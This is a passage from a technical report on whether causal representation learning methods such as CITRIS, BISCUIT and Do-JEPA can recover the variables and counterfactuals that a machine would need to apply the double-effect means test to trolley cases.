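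Soft interventions usually give weaker results. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares methods, several of which recover each variable only up to a mix with its ancestors, the variables upstream of it, and the graph only up to its ancestral relations. For the push case, such a graph would show that the push comes before the hit and the hit before the rescue, but not whether the push also contributes to the rescue by another route.

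All these methods need a lot of control over the world. When each intervention targets a single variable, the number of environments needed grows in proportion to the number of variables. Recovering a variable for a person's injury would require at least one environment in which only the injury mechanism changes. It would be unethical to injure people to collect such data, so the environments would have to come from simulations or from accidents that happen to meet this condition.

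### Changes that affect several variables

In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023), Jin and Syrgkanis observed that the great majority of guarantees assumed hard interventions on single variables, and asked what a learner can do with more varied environments. Ng and colleagues made this question precise: interventions can be soft and can act on several variables at once, and the learner does not know their targets.

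The method of Ng and colleagues uses second derivatives of the logarithm of the joint density. If the second derivative with respect to two different variables is zero, those variables are independent given all the others. This shows which variables are connected but not the direction of each connection, because the derivative is the same in either order, and earlier work went no further than this.

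To find the directions, Ng and colleagues assume that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise. A variable with no effects then appears in the log density only in the term −(zᵢ − fᵢ)²/(2σ²), where fᵢ is its value without noise and σ² is the noise variance. The second derivative of the log density with respect to zᵢ is therefore the constant −1/σ². If a variable has effects, it appears in other terms too, and the second derivative generally varies. The method finds a variable whose second derivative is constant, takes its neighbours in the network as its direct causes, removes it and repeats.

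This recovers the whole graph even when the mixing function has no particular form, but it needs many environments. For four variables with the three connections of the trolley's side-effect case, one of the conditions alone requires 12 sufficiently different environments, and another condition raises the number. (The theory also assumes continuous variables, so it would apply to a version of the trolley case with degrees of danger and injury.)

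The variables themselves remain ambiguous, because Ng and colleagues recover each one only up to a mixture with its surrounding parents. These are the direct causes of a variable that also directly cause every one of its effects. If a variable has no effects in the model, all its direct causes count as surrounding parents. In the side-effect case, neither the safety of the five nor the hit on the one person has effects in the graph, so each might be recovered as a mixture with the diversion of the trolley.

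Other work instead restricts the system being observed. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews a result that requires each latent variable to have at least two "pure children", which are variables with no other direct cause. It also describes a 2026 result for linear models whose causal strengths vary with an observed context. That result recovers the variables up to order and scale, but only if the causal influences vanish in some reference condition. In every case, the model must limit which parts of the mechanisms and the measuring process may change between environments.

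### Before and after, and several views

Brehmer and colleagues use pairs of images, one from before an intervention and one from after it, instead of separate datasets. The learner gets no label for which variable the intervention targeted. Only the target's background factor changes between the two images, so the second is in effect a counterfactual version of the first.

Their theorem assumes that each intervention is hard and affects at most one variable, that every variable is the target in some of the pairs, and that all variables are continuous. If an intervention changes only the worker's distance, the speed is the same in both images, whereas both rotated variables have changed. An intervention on a cause also changes its effects, but of the background factors inferred from the two images, only the target's differs. The learner can therefore sort the pairs by target. Because a hard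 intervention draws the target's new value independently of everything that came before, the learned variable that matches the target cannot mix in information about any other variable.

The guarantee is unusually strong because it covers the variables, the graph and the equations, up to reordering the variables and transforming each one separately. It therefore comes closest to the full structural causal model that a counterfactual requires. But it depends heavily on its assumptions. Brehmer and colleagues expect that real video will rarely match the idealized pairs, because other things also change between two frames. In their simulations, the method separated about 10 variables reliably and got worse beyond that. It also had difficulty when lights were simply on or off, which violates the assumption that variables are continuous, as would a variable for whether a person lives or dies.

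Interventions are not necessary when there are several cameras. Suppose one camera's image depends on the trolley's speed and the worker's distance, and another's depends on the distance and the brightness of a lamp. A learner computes one number from each image, and the two numbers must always match. If either number depended on the speed or the brightness, it would sometimes change while the other did not, so both can depend only on the distance. The learner must also keep as much information as possible, because otherwise it could meet the requirement by always returning 0. Yao and colleagues explain that such methods recover, as a block, the variables that the views share. Comparing different combinations of views can narrow the blocks down, sometimes to a single variable. These comparisons do not help recover a variable that affects only one camera.

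### One principle behind many results

A value stays the same in the camera example, a distribution in the environments, and the rule that leads from one moment to the next in the sequences. Yao and colleagues argue that much of the field relies on this same idea, which they call the invariance principle. Their theorem requires that the encoder preserve all the information about a group of variables and that some known property of the group stay the same across certain observations. The property must also fail if the calculation includes any variable from outside the group. Under these conditions, the learner recovers the group as a block.

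Thirty existing results are special cases of a theorem on recovering invariant variables. The theorem does not directly cover the line of work behind the iVAE, and it leaves out discrete variables. It also requires knowing which observations share which invariance. It gives no general guarantee for variables that change, but these can be recovered if they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder preserves all the information in the image.

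The principle does not require the invariance to come from a cause. Yao and colleagues simulated the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and gave Z₂ a new distribution, but let Z₃ continue to follow the old values of Z₂. A real intervention on Z₂ should also change Z₃. A method designed for interventions nevertheless recovered Z₁ and Z₃ as a block, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, and excluded Z₂, with an R² of 0.065. A learner can therefore find the right variables without learning any of the causal relations between them.

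Once the learner has separated the individual variables, it still needs a way to recover the causal graph. Yao and colleagues list two main routes. One uses suitable interventions, such as a pair of hard interventions on every variable. The other restricts the form of the equations, for example by requiring that noise be added to the influence of the causes. Graph methods also commonly assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

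The trolley models in the previous section violate faithfulness because their equations are deterministic. Once we know whether the bystander acted, we know the values of S, H and G, so learning S gives no further information about H, even though an arrow runs directly from S to H in the side-effect case. A switch that sometimes sticks or a trolley that sometimes stops by itself would supply the missing variation. The cases that philosophers have simplified the most leave out such variation, which makes them difficult for these methods.

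Yao and colleagues also tried the principle on videos of ants in groups of three, to estimate how exposure to a chemical changes grooming. They penalized differences in prediction error between experiments. With one of two ways of choosing the training data, the average bias of the estimated effect fell from 100% of the true effect to 20%. This is useful evidence from real recordings, but human annotators had marked the frames that showed grooming, so the learner only had to recognize an effect variable that people had already defined.

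### How much data recovery takes

An identifiability theorem assumes unlimited data, and much less theory exists for finite samples. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) provides explicit error bounds for the linear case, where each observation is a weighted sum of the latent variables and each latent variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

Intervening on several variables at once also reduces the number of environments needed. For any two variables, one environment must hold the first constant and leave the second free, and another must do the reverse. Six environments are enough for 20 variables, because there are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six, so each variable can be held constant in a different set of three. Intervening on one variable at a time would require about 20 environments. With multi-target interventions, the number needed grows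 only with the logarithm of the number of variables, and no method can improve on that rate, even one that observes all the variables directly. The method also needs data without interventions at two noise levels, and each variable's noise must change by a different factor between them.

The learner is not told which variables each environment holds constant. A constant variable adds no variation to the observations, so each environment shows only the patterns that its free variables produce. The learner counts how many independent patterns different environments share, and uses these counts to work out which variables each environment holds constant. For each variable, it then takes all the environments in which that variable is free and keeps the one pattern they share, which must belong to that variable. Finally, it compares the latent variables at the two noise levels to find the causal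 arrows between them.

With n samples, the error in the estimated mixing shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. An earlier bound by Acartürk and colleagues, for single-target interventions, shrinks only in proportion to 1/∜n, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Both bounds leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many images a particular problem needs.

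Weak arrows in the causal graph are harder to recover. The graph is guaranteed to be recoverable only if its weakest arrow is stronger than a threshold, which grows in proportion to the number of variables and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. If the weakest arrow is half as strong, the learner needs about four times as many samples. A moral reasoner may well depend on a weak arrow, for instance when an act only slightly raises the risk of a death.

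Images do not fit the linear model well. A moving trolley covers some pixels and uncovers others, whereas under a linear model, moving it twice as far would change every pixel by twice as much. The results apply more naturally to measurements such as gene activity, and Lee and colleagues describe the results as a first step towards nonlinear models.

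## Does a double-effect verdict survive the ambiguity that remains?

Even with unlimited data, a learner recovers causal variables only up to some ambiguity, and some ambiguities matter more to a moral verdict than others. The trolley calculations below are original to this report because the identifiability theorems do not cover such verdicts.

In both trolley cases the bystander has acted, so A, S, H and G all equal 1. The means test keeps A at 1, sets the hit H to 0 and checks whether the five are still safe (G). The correct answer is G = 1 for the switch and G = 0 for the push. The table shows the answer a program gets when it runs the test on learned variables.

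| What the program has to work with | G, side-effect case | G, means case |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable separately, with labels | 1 | 0 |
| Each variable separately, but the hit has a flipped sign and no label | 1 | 1 |
| H and S as one block, reset to "nothing happened" | 0 | 0 |
| H and S partly mixed, with a weight of 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

### Order, scale and sign

If the learner records the hit as 4 and its absence as 1, someone must label the variable and mark which value means "no hit". The program can then set the variable to 1, and the test works as before. Reordering the variables or applying a reversible function to their values doesn't affect the test either, because each true value still has exactly one learned value.

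A nonlinear transformation can change whether the proportionality condition is met, though. If the learner returns H + H³ for a graded injury H, an injury of 2 appears as 10 and an injury of 1 as 2, so an injury twice as severe looks five times as severe. Weighing harms against benefits requires the whole scale, whereas the means test requires only the value that stands for no harm.

A flipped sign is more dangerous. In the domino example of Brehmer and colleagues, "standing" and "fallen" are equally good variables, and so are "hit" and "not hit". Suppose H is 1 when the trolley hits the person, and the learner returns 1 − H without a label. A program that treats 0 as "no harm" would set the variable to 0, which makes the trolley hit the person. The five are safe with or without this change, so the push passes the test. The push also lowers the variable from 1 to 0, so the program would count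 it as preventing a harm. One labelled picture of a hit would correct the mistake, but more unlabelled data would leave the sign ambiguous.

### Blocks and mixtures

Block recovery identifies a group of learned numbers that describes the hit and the diversion together, but the program cannot change one without the other. It can still copy the whole block from another recording. If nothing happened in that recording, copying it sets both H and S to 0. The trolley then continues towards the five, so the program classifies the hit as a means, which is right for the push but wrong for the switch.

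A different recording does not help. Suppose it shows a trolley that missed the five and hit nobody, so that copying it sets H to 0 and S to 1. The five are then safe in both cases, because their safety depends only on S and the program has set S itself. The program therefore permits the push. The means test works only if S can change in response to H.

Blocks also make tests of intention unreliable. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. If the money and the car form one block, a program can only test what Bob would do if both outcomes were going to happen anyway. He would then have no reason to start the fire, so he appears to have intended both.

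The method of Ng and colleagues can leave the hit mixed with the diversion that causes it. To see the effect, treat the side-effect case as continuous, with H = S = 1 and G = S, and let the learned variables be:

- L₁ = H + 0.5S, which starts at 1.5
- L₂ = S − 0.5H, which starts at 0.5

The program treats L₁ as the hit, sets it to 0 and holds L₂ at 0.5. The first equation then gives H = −0.5S. Substituting this into the second gives 1.25S = 0.5, so S = 0.4 and H = −0.2. The benefit falls from 1 to 0.4, so 60% of it seems to depend on a harm that contributed nothing. The value of H is also impossible, since a trolley cannot hit anyone by a negative amount. A mixing weight of 0.1 would remove about 11% of the benefit, and a weight of 1 would remove all of it. The program also gets S = 0.4 in the means case, because fixing both learned variables fixes S.

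The mean correlation coefficient would not reveal this problem. H and S both equal A in these cases, so L₁ is always 1.5A and L₂ is always 0.5A. Each correlates perfectly with the variable it is supposed to match, which gives a score of 1.

### What trying out actions cannot show

The switch and the push give the same values of S, H and G for each value of A, so a robot would get identical records from the two cases even if it tried acting and not acting a million times each.

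Chance variation in whether the harm (H) occurs can help distinguish harm as a side effect from harm as a means. Suppose the harm fails to occur in 100 of 1,000 acts. In the side-effect case, the worker jumps clear and the trolley still takes the side track, so the five survive in all 100. In the means case, the person misses the track and nothing stops the trolley, so the five survive in none of them. These chance outcomes replace an experiment on H that nobody could ethically carry out.

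This reasoning assumes no hidden common cause, meaning nothing unobserved affects both the harm and the benefit. Suppose an alert driver sometimes sees the push and brakes in time. The trolley then hits nobody and the five survive, so the harm in the push case looks like a side effect. If a switch sometimes jams, the worker survives and the five die whenever it does, so hitting the worker looks like a means of saving the five. A separate variable for the diversion would reveal the jam, but a block that combined the diversion with the hit might not.

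The means test also sets two variables at once, the act and the harm, and experiments on each one separately may not predict the result. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) gives an example with two models, each with two actions and one outcome. In both models, a background condition triggers the first action, the second action normally happens only after the first, and the outcome requires both the background condition and the second action. In one model, the outcome also requires the first action. Observation and experiments on either action alone give the same results for both models. The results differ only if someone prevents the first action while forcing the second. The outcome then never happens in the model that requires both actions, but sometimes happens in the other.

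### The single case

Suppose an experimenter could set the harm directly and kept the act fixed. The five survive in 500 of 1,000 runs with the harm, and in 500 of 1,000 runs without it. Two models explain these results equally well:

- The harm makes no difference. In half the runs the five survive either way, and in the other half they die either way.
- The harm always makes a difference. In half the runs it saves the five, and in the other half it kills them.

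If the harm occurred in a run and the five survived, the first model implies that they would have survived without the harm, and the second implies that they would have died. Both models fit every experiment, so the means test has no definite answer for this run. More runs would not help, because each run happens either with the harm or without it. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) uses this kind of yes/no structure to show that observation and intervention together can leave counterfactuals undetermined. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, make the same point about a patient who recovered after treatment. In general, experiments cannot establish whether she would have recovered without it.

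Strong effects leave less room for disagreement. If the five survive in 90% of runs with the harm and 10% without it, then in at most 10% of runs would they have survived either way. The harm was therefore necessary in at least 80 of every 90 runs where it occurred and they survived. In the previous example, the 100 lucky escapes had all-or-nothing results, which are enough to decide the means test for every run if there is no hidden common cause.

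Graded outcomes have the same problem. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomized drug trial in which average health is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and her health was 5, about 2.8 below average. In one model, each person stays about as far above or below the average at either dose, so Alice's health would have been about 6.9 at dose 6. In the other, people who are below average at dose 4 are above average at dose 6, and her health would have been about 12.6. Both models predict the same population-level results at every dose. De Lara calls the choice between such models arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and proposes that analysts state it separately from the claims that experiments can test.

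Many learners make this choice implicitly. A model that simply adds noise to the influence of the causes can only give the first answer for Alice. *CAFE* (2026) proves that, under some technical conditions, additive models that fit the same data differ only by constants, which cancel in a counterfactual. For example, if one model puts average health 1 point higher than another at every dose, it also puts Alice's personal deviation 1 point lower, so both predict the same health for her at dose 6. But the data can't show that the noise is additive in the way the means test requires.

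### Assumptions that close the gap

Additive noise is stronger than necessary. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that observational data determine the counterfactuals for an outcome measured by a single number if:

- The noise is independent of the causes, so there is no hidden common cause.
- Each value of the noise gives a different outcome.
- For every setting of the causes, more noise always raises the outcome, or for every setting it always lowers it.

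Under these conditions, everyone keeps their rank when the causes change. Alice's first model meets them, but her second does not, because the same background factor helps people at one dose and hurts them at the other.

Sometimes there are good reasons to accept such a condition. In a simulation of video streaming, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues estimated what the download speed would have been at another video quality. The hidden factor was the capacity of the network link, and more capacity means a faster download at any quality. When the qualities were chosen at random, their squared error was 4.1% of a standard simulator's. They also give conditions that allow hidden common causes of a treatment and its outcome, for example when a randomized variable affects the outcome only through the treatment.

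These conditions are a poor fit for a two-valued outcome such as life or death. If the outcome has only two values, so must the noise. If the higher noise value always gives the higher outcome, the noise alone determines the outcome, and the cause has no effect. A yes/no means test therefore needs a different assumption, such as that hitting the person never endangers the five. In the experiment with 500 survivors in each group, this assumption would rule out the second model, which includes runs in which the harm kills the five. Equal survival rates cannot confirm the assumption, so someone who knows about trolleys has to supply it.

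The rotation problem returns when outcomes have several dimensions. In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) start with a correct model whose noise consists of two independent normal variables, then rotate the noise for only some settings of the causes. The rotated noise has the same distribution, so the new model fits the data just as well, but it gives different counterfactuals when the noise is rotated in the observed setting and not in the hypothetical one, or the reverse. Applying the same rotation in every setting would not change the counterfactuals. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, show more generally that a model can answer every counterfactual question correctly without recovering the noise exactly.

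To check for this ambiguity in practice, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman train a second model to fit the data as well as the first while making its counterfactuals as different as possible. In an example that met the conditions for a unique answer, any difference worsened the fit. In an example that did not meet them, the counterfactuals could differ by about as much as the typical effect of changing the cause before the fit worsened. A moral reasoner could use the same check and withhold its verdict if two well-fitting models gave different results on the means test. *CEPAE* (2026), which estimates counterfactuals for time series, acknowledges that the impossibility result applies to its method but argues that small errors may be tolerable in some applications. That argument is harder to accept when a small error could turn a permission into a prohibition.

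De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, extend the idea of keeping one's rank to several dimensions. They use the function that turns noise into outcomes while moving points as little as possible, measured by average squared distance, which is unique under their conditions. In a test with no hidden common cause, where the task was to work out the other points on an ellipse from one of them, the average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for the 2023 method of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. But real mechanisms need not move points as little as possible, and we cannot tell from observational data whether they do. The method also improved scores on chest X-rays, such as whether undoing an edit restores the original image, but De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that these scores do not establish causal validity.

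Another way to close the gap is to collect counterfactual data, such as the before-and-after pairs that Brehmer and colleagues use. They note that one can rewrite almost any smooth model in the form their theorem requires without changing its predictions about interventions, but that the rewriting can change its counterfactuals.

Some physical experiments can produce such data too. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample directly, and *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies what else one can infer from the samples. The experimenter gives one mechanism a changed value of a variable while the other mechanisms receive the original. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains, this requires an interface that the experimenter can manipulate.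 For example, if a trolley had an automatic brake with a collision sensor, an experimenter could let the trolley hit a dummy and send the brake a "no collision" signal. If a body stops the trolley by its weight alone, there is no signal to change. The means test compares two versions of the same rescue, one with the hit and one without it, and no experiment can produce both.

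## Can a machine learn which variables its own actions change?

When a robot moves something, such as by pressing a button or pushing a box, it intervenes on some variables but not others, and its camera records what happens next. Several methods use such recordings to separate the latent variables. They differ mainly in how much information they need about each action.

Video without action labels is a weaker source. Kim argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) that a model can predict what it observes without learning how the scene would develop under a different action.

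### When someone labels the target

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, learn from video in which a label on each frame names the variables that an intervention has just changed. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the parts of the method:

1. An encoder turns each frame into a set of latent numbers.
2. An assignment function gives each number to one of the causal variables, or to a leftover group that belongs to none of them.
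3. A transition model predicts each variable's next value from the previous frame and from the label.

Training adjusts all three together. Suppose a learned number mixes the trolley's speed with the worker's distance from the switch. It changes when the label is for speed alone, and also when the label is for distance alone. The transition model allows each variable to respond only to its own label, so it predicts the mixed number badly, and training favours numbers that keep speed and distance separate.

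A variable may have several dimensions, and the method can isolate only the part that the interventions affect. Lippe (2022) calls this part the minimal causal variable in the talk *Learning Causal Variables from Temporal Sequences with Interventions*. Suppose the variable "the worker" includes both position and health, and the interventions only move the worker. Position then gets its own group, but health may not. A moral reasoner could therefore miss a harm because nobody had caused or prevented it in the training data.

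For the stronger version of its method, *CITRIS* reports R² values of 0.98 to 1.00 between true variables and their learned counterparts in simulated images, and at most 0.04 for mismatched pairs. With object shapes absent from training, the values were 0.94 and 0.15.

CITRIS assumes that no variable affects another within one time step. *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* drops this assumption, which creates a circular problem because the learner needs the graph to find the variables and the variables to find the graph. For example, suppose that speed and distance are unconnected. A learner could replace distance with the sum of the two, draw an arrow from speed to the sum, and fit the data equally well. The paper addresses this with interventions that cut a variable off from its causes within the same step. After such an intervention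 on distance, the sum still depends on speed, so the learner can reject the sum as a variable.

The need for labels remains the main obstacle. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses CITRIS to find equations of motion from images, but still needs the intervention target labeled at every step. Labels are easy to supply if a robot has one button for each variable. But to label a shove in a crowd, someone must already have a list of the variables it could affect, and the learner was supposed to find that list. Success in simulation also hasn't carried over to real images so far. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), CITRIS failed on pictures of a simple physical device.

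### When the target is unknown

*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) does not use these labels. With each frame, the learner receives only a description of the agent's action, such as the angles of a robot's motors. The method assumes that the agent affects each variable through an on-off switch that the learner cannot observe. When the switch is on, the variable follows a different rule from its usual one. The switch's setting can depend on the scene as well as the action, because a moving arm hits a ball only if the ball is in its way.

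The rotated variables from the earlier example show why this helps. Suppose one lever raises the trolley's average speed (Z₁) by 1 and another raises the worker's average distance (Z₂) by 1. The averages are then:

| Levers pulled | Z₁ | Z₂ | W₁ | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Distance only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

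Each true variable has two possible averages, but each rotated variable has three, which a single on-off switch cannot produce. The learner can therefore reject the rotated pair even though only the averages change. The iVAE's guarantee does not rule out linear mixtures in that case.

To learn the switches, BISCUIT uses two small neural networks for each latent number. One estimates the switch setting from the action and the previous frame, and the other predicts the number's next value from the previous frame and that setting. Forcing the switches to be on or off from the start worked poorly, so training allows values in between and gradually pushes them toward on or off.

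The theorem behind the method requires every variable to have its own pattern of interaction. No switch may be fixed or determined by another variable's switch. If the switches depend only on the action, ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 different actions can be enough for K variables. For 18 variables that is 6 actions, while an earlier method that Lippe and colleagues use for comparison needs at least 37. The interactions must also change the variables in sufficiently varied ways, and no variable may affect another within a time step.

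These conditions are hard to meet in the trolley case. The bystander's lever moves the trolley, which in turn causes the hit and the rescue. If the data contain no other action, the switches for the hit and the rescue are always off and the theorem doesn't apply. The learner would also need data on actions that directly injure or protect people, in different combinations, which again suggests using simulated data.

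### A robot's workspace and a kitchen

Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT against three other methods in two simulated environments. In CausalWorld, a robot with three fingers touches a cube and changes its colour and position, and the learner receives the images and the motor angles. For BISCUIT, the average R² between each true variable and its best match was 0.97, against 0.32 for the best of the other methods. The cube's position, speed and rotation counted as a single variable in this score because the same touches affect all three.

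The learned switch for the cube was less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines missed collisions and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Collisions occur in only about 5% of frames, so this score is far better than guessing, and many of the errors were the switch turning on one frame early. An error of one frame may still be too large for a program that has to decide who touched whom before a fall.

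The other environment, iTHOR, is a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, including the state of the stove and the location of a plate. The learner sees where in the image the agent clicked to open, move or switch on an object. BISCUIT reached an R² of 0.96, against 0.63 for the best competitor, but it failed to separate the egg from the plate, the only two objects the agent can pick up. Lippe and colleagues suggest that it failed because the positions of the two are strongly related, since the agent can hold only one at a time and they can never occupy the same place. The harm and the benefit of a single act may be just as strongly related, and so just as hard to separate.

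They also edited the learned variables directly, by taking the numbers for a burning stove from one image, putting them into another and decoding the result. The new image showed a burning stove beside a raw egg, which never happens in the simulator because the egg cooks as soon as the stove comes on. So the program could change one variable and hold the rest fixed. The means test also requires everything downstream of the change to respond, which this edit deliberately prevents.

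### Actions that touch few variables

Lachapelle and colleagues instead use the clue that an action usually affects only a few variables directly. In the lever example, each lever changes only one of the true variables but both of the rotated ones, so preferring fewer arrows again favours speed and distance.

An action that directly changes only a few variables can still have extensive total effects. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, built test worlds with known causal graphs to study how effects spread. In one, heavy blocks push lighter ones, and an intervention on one variable can affect everything downstream of it. A sparse action, such as a single push, can therefore start a long chain of harms.

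Lippe and colleagues say the method also requires that no two variables have the same set of direct causes. In the side-effect case, the diversion is the only direct cause of both the hit and the safety of the five, so the condition fails unless each also depends on its own past. In Lippe and colleagues' tests, the sparsity method scored 0.32 in the robot environment and 0.61 in the kitchen. Even on artificial images that mostly met its assumptions, it did worse than BISCUIT, so it may also be hard to train.

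### Two futures from one starting point

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, train a model on the change that an action makes. They work with latent world models, which encode a scene as a set of numbers and predict how those numbers will change, given an action. Such a model usually learns from logs of what happened next. It can therefore credit the action with changes that merely tend to accompany it. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects from the model during training, which changes what the model sees and leaves the events themselves alone. Do-JEPA changes the events:

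1. Save the complete state of a simulator, including the state of its random-number generator.
2. Run it forward with an action a and encode the resulting future as zᵃ.
3. Restore the saved state, run it forward with a reference action a₀ and encode that future as zᵃ⁰. Everything else, including later actions, stays the same.
4. Train the model so that the difference between its two predictions matches the true difference, Δz = zᵃ − zᵃ⁰.

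Suppose a block's position is 7 after the action and 4 after the reference action, while a lamp's brightness is 2 in both futures. The difference is 3 for the block and 0 for the lamp, so training does not reward the model for linking the lamp to the action. Because both futures share the same random events, the difference measures the effect in this particular case rather than an average over similar cases. After training, the model predicts both futures using only past observations and the two actions.

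Resani and Shi first tested this in an artificial system with four objects in a ring and three irrelevant variables. The irrelevant variables were strongly correlated with the action during training, and this correlation was reversed in the test. A model that had to send each action into a single variable always selected an irrelevant one, so sparsity can limit how many variables an action enters without finding the right one. Training the model on Δz did not help, because later steps could carry the effect to wherever it was needed. When training also rewarded the model for selecting the variable that responded first, it found the right object in 99.95% of cases. This version also had a sharper selection setting, which may account for part of the gain.

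Prediction accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the model with the lowest errors in this experiment did not represent which variables the action directly affected.

### How much the comparison helps

The main test with images used Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. Resani and Shi took an existing world model and trained it further on 10,000 pairs of futures, each pairing the result of an action with the result of not moving. They also trained a control model on the same futures as ordinary examples, without comparing the two in each pair. Because both models used the same recordings, any advantage over the control must come from the comparison.

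The comparison reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%, from 0.213 to 0.153, and the three training runs gave similar results. But this error is a distance in each model's own latent space, which may not correspond to anything physical. When Resani and Shi translated the predictions into movements of the block, the error fell by only 7% for pairs in which the block moved. Both models were then about as inaccurate as one that always predicts no movement.

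The better-known physical figure comes from a separate experiment, in which the models trained on action sequences from expert demonstrations. The comparison reduced the physical error by 13.5% on new sequences of the same kind. Both models were also much more accurate, with errors of 10 to 12 pixels against 19.7 for predicting no movement. Training on the original, more artificial actions instead made the physical error on these sequences about 6% higher than the control's. So the benefit depends on practising the kind of action that the model will later have to judge, which is a problem if that action is harmful, such as pushing a person off a bridge.

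In CausalWorld, Resani and Shi trained the models from scratch. The comparison reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% when they changed the block's mass and friction, but it made predictions of what actually happens 51% to 53% less accurate. The models also became worse at telling whether the block would move at all. Resani and Shi avoided most of the loss of accuracy by adding the comparison only after a model had finished training. The accuracy of ordinary predictions then stayed between 4% below and 2% above the control's, and the error in predicted effects still fell by 8% to 13%.

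A moral reasoner needs both the predicted difference, which indicates what the act contributed, and the ordinary prediction, which indicates how badly off people will be. Better effect predictions did not lead to better decisions. After full retraining on the Push-T pairs, the model's planning success rate fell from 94% to 54%, and the control's fell to 58%. A small add-on that left the original model unchanged avoided the loss but brought no improvement.

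### From a difference to a list of effects

Δz leaves out whatever would have happened anyway, so it looks like a natural starting point for the list of effects that a double-effect reasoner needs. But the models in the main image tests encode the whole scene as 192 numbers, with no separate entry for each object. Δz is also 192 numbers, with no indication of which ones stand for a person.

The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. In CausalWorld, two directions in this 192-dimensional space accounted for about 99.8% of the physical error, so a large change in the other directions may correspond to almost no change in the block. A model can also identify what an action affects without correctly predicting how. In PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles, one of Resani and Shi's models was much better than a control at finding the objects that would respond to a new ball, but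 worse at predicting which way they would move. A reasoner with that model might predict that an action will affect a person, but not whether it will help or hurt them.

Anyone who can save and restore the full state of a simulated scene already has its variables, because a programmer wrote them. The learned model is still useful for recognizing the same effects later in images of places where the full state is unavailable. Real trials cannot supply exact pairs, because neither the starting state nor the random events repeat. Resani and Shi warn that differences between such trials are noisy and may be biased.

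### Compared with what?

An effect in this sense is always relative to the reference action. Suppose the bystander at the switch could also sound a horn, which would clear the five people off the track in time. Turning the switch then has different effects depending on the comparison:

| Reference action | Effects of turning the switch |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Five people live, one dies |
| Sound the horn | One person dies |
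| Turn the switch | None |

With doing nothing as the reference, the switch seems to bring a large benefit and some harm, and may satisfy the proportionality condition. With the horn as the reference, it brings only a death. The bottom row shows that an act has no effects when it is its own reference. So if the reference is doing nothing, a bystander who lets five people die has an empty list of effects.

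Resani and Shi use no movement as the reference in Push-T and a mirrored movement of the robot's joints in CausalWorld. The mirrored movement is a reasonable reference for studying a block, but it could hide a harm to a person. If both movements would break the same arm, the difference between the two futures would not include the broken arm.

A program doesn't need a new model for each reference. The difference between turning the switch and sounding the horn equals the effect of turning the switch relative to doing nothing, minus the effect of sounding the horn relative to doing nothing. A program could therefore compare every available action, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blame requires. Errors in the two predictions may add up, though, and someone still has to decide which alternatives the agent could reasonably have taken, because that can't be read from the pixels.

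### Which effect led to which?

The switch and the push have the same effects relative to doing nothing, so even a perfect list of effects is not enough to apply the means test.

Do-JEPA also has a training signal for the order of effects. If one object starts to respond one step later than another, the earlier object counts as a candidate cause of the later response. With this signal, the model recovered all four true arrows in the artificial ring in each of three runs. But the result depended on the frame rate. In a similar system with six objects, the F1 score for the arrows fell from 0.999 to 0.549 when two causal steps took place between observations, while prediction error hardly changed. Resani and Shi explain that at this rate a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, gives the same data as a fork, in which A causes both B and C. The same difference separates the push, which is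 a chain from the hit to the rescue, from the switch, which is a fork.

A faster camera would not always solve this. Suppose the side track is short, so that the trolley kills the worker one step before it would have reached the five. The futures then differ first in the worker's death and, one step later, in the survival of the five. The timing rule therefore makes the death a candidate cause of the rescue, although the death did nothing to save the five.

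A simulator could settle the question by running a third future for the means test, in which the action goes ahead but the trolley passes through the person without touching them. Do-JEPA doesn't run such futures, because its paired futures differ only in the action. To add them, a programmer would have to specify which collision to suppress, and so define the harm variable by hand.

### A motor command is not yet a push

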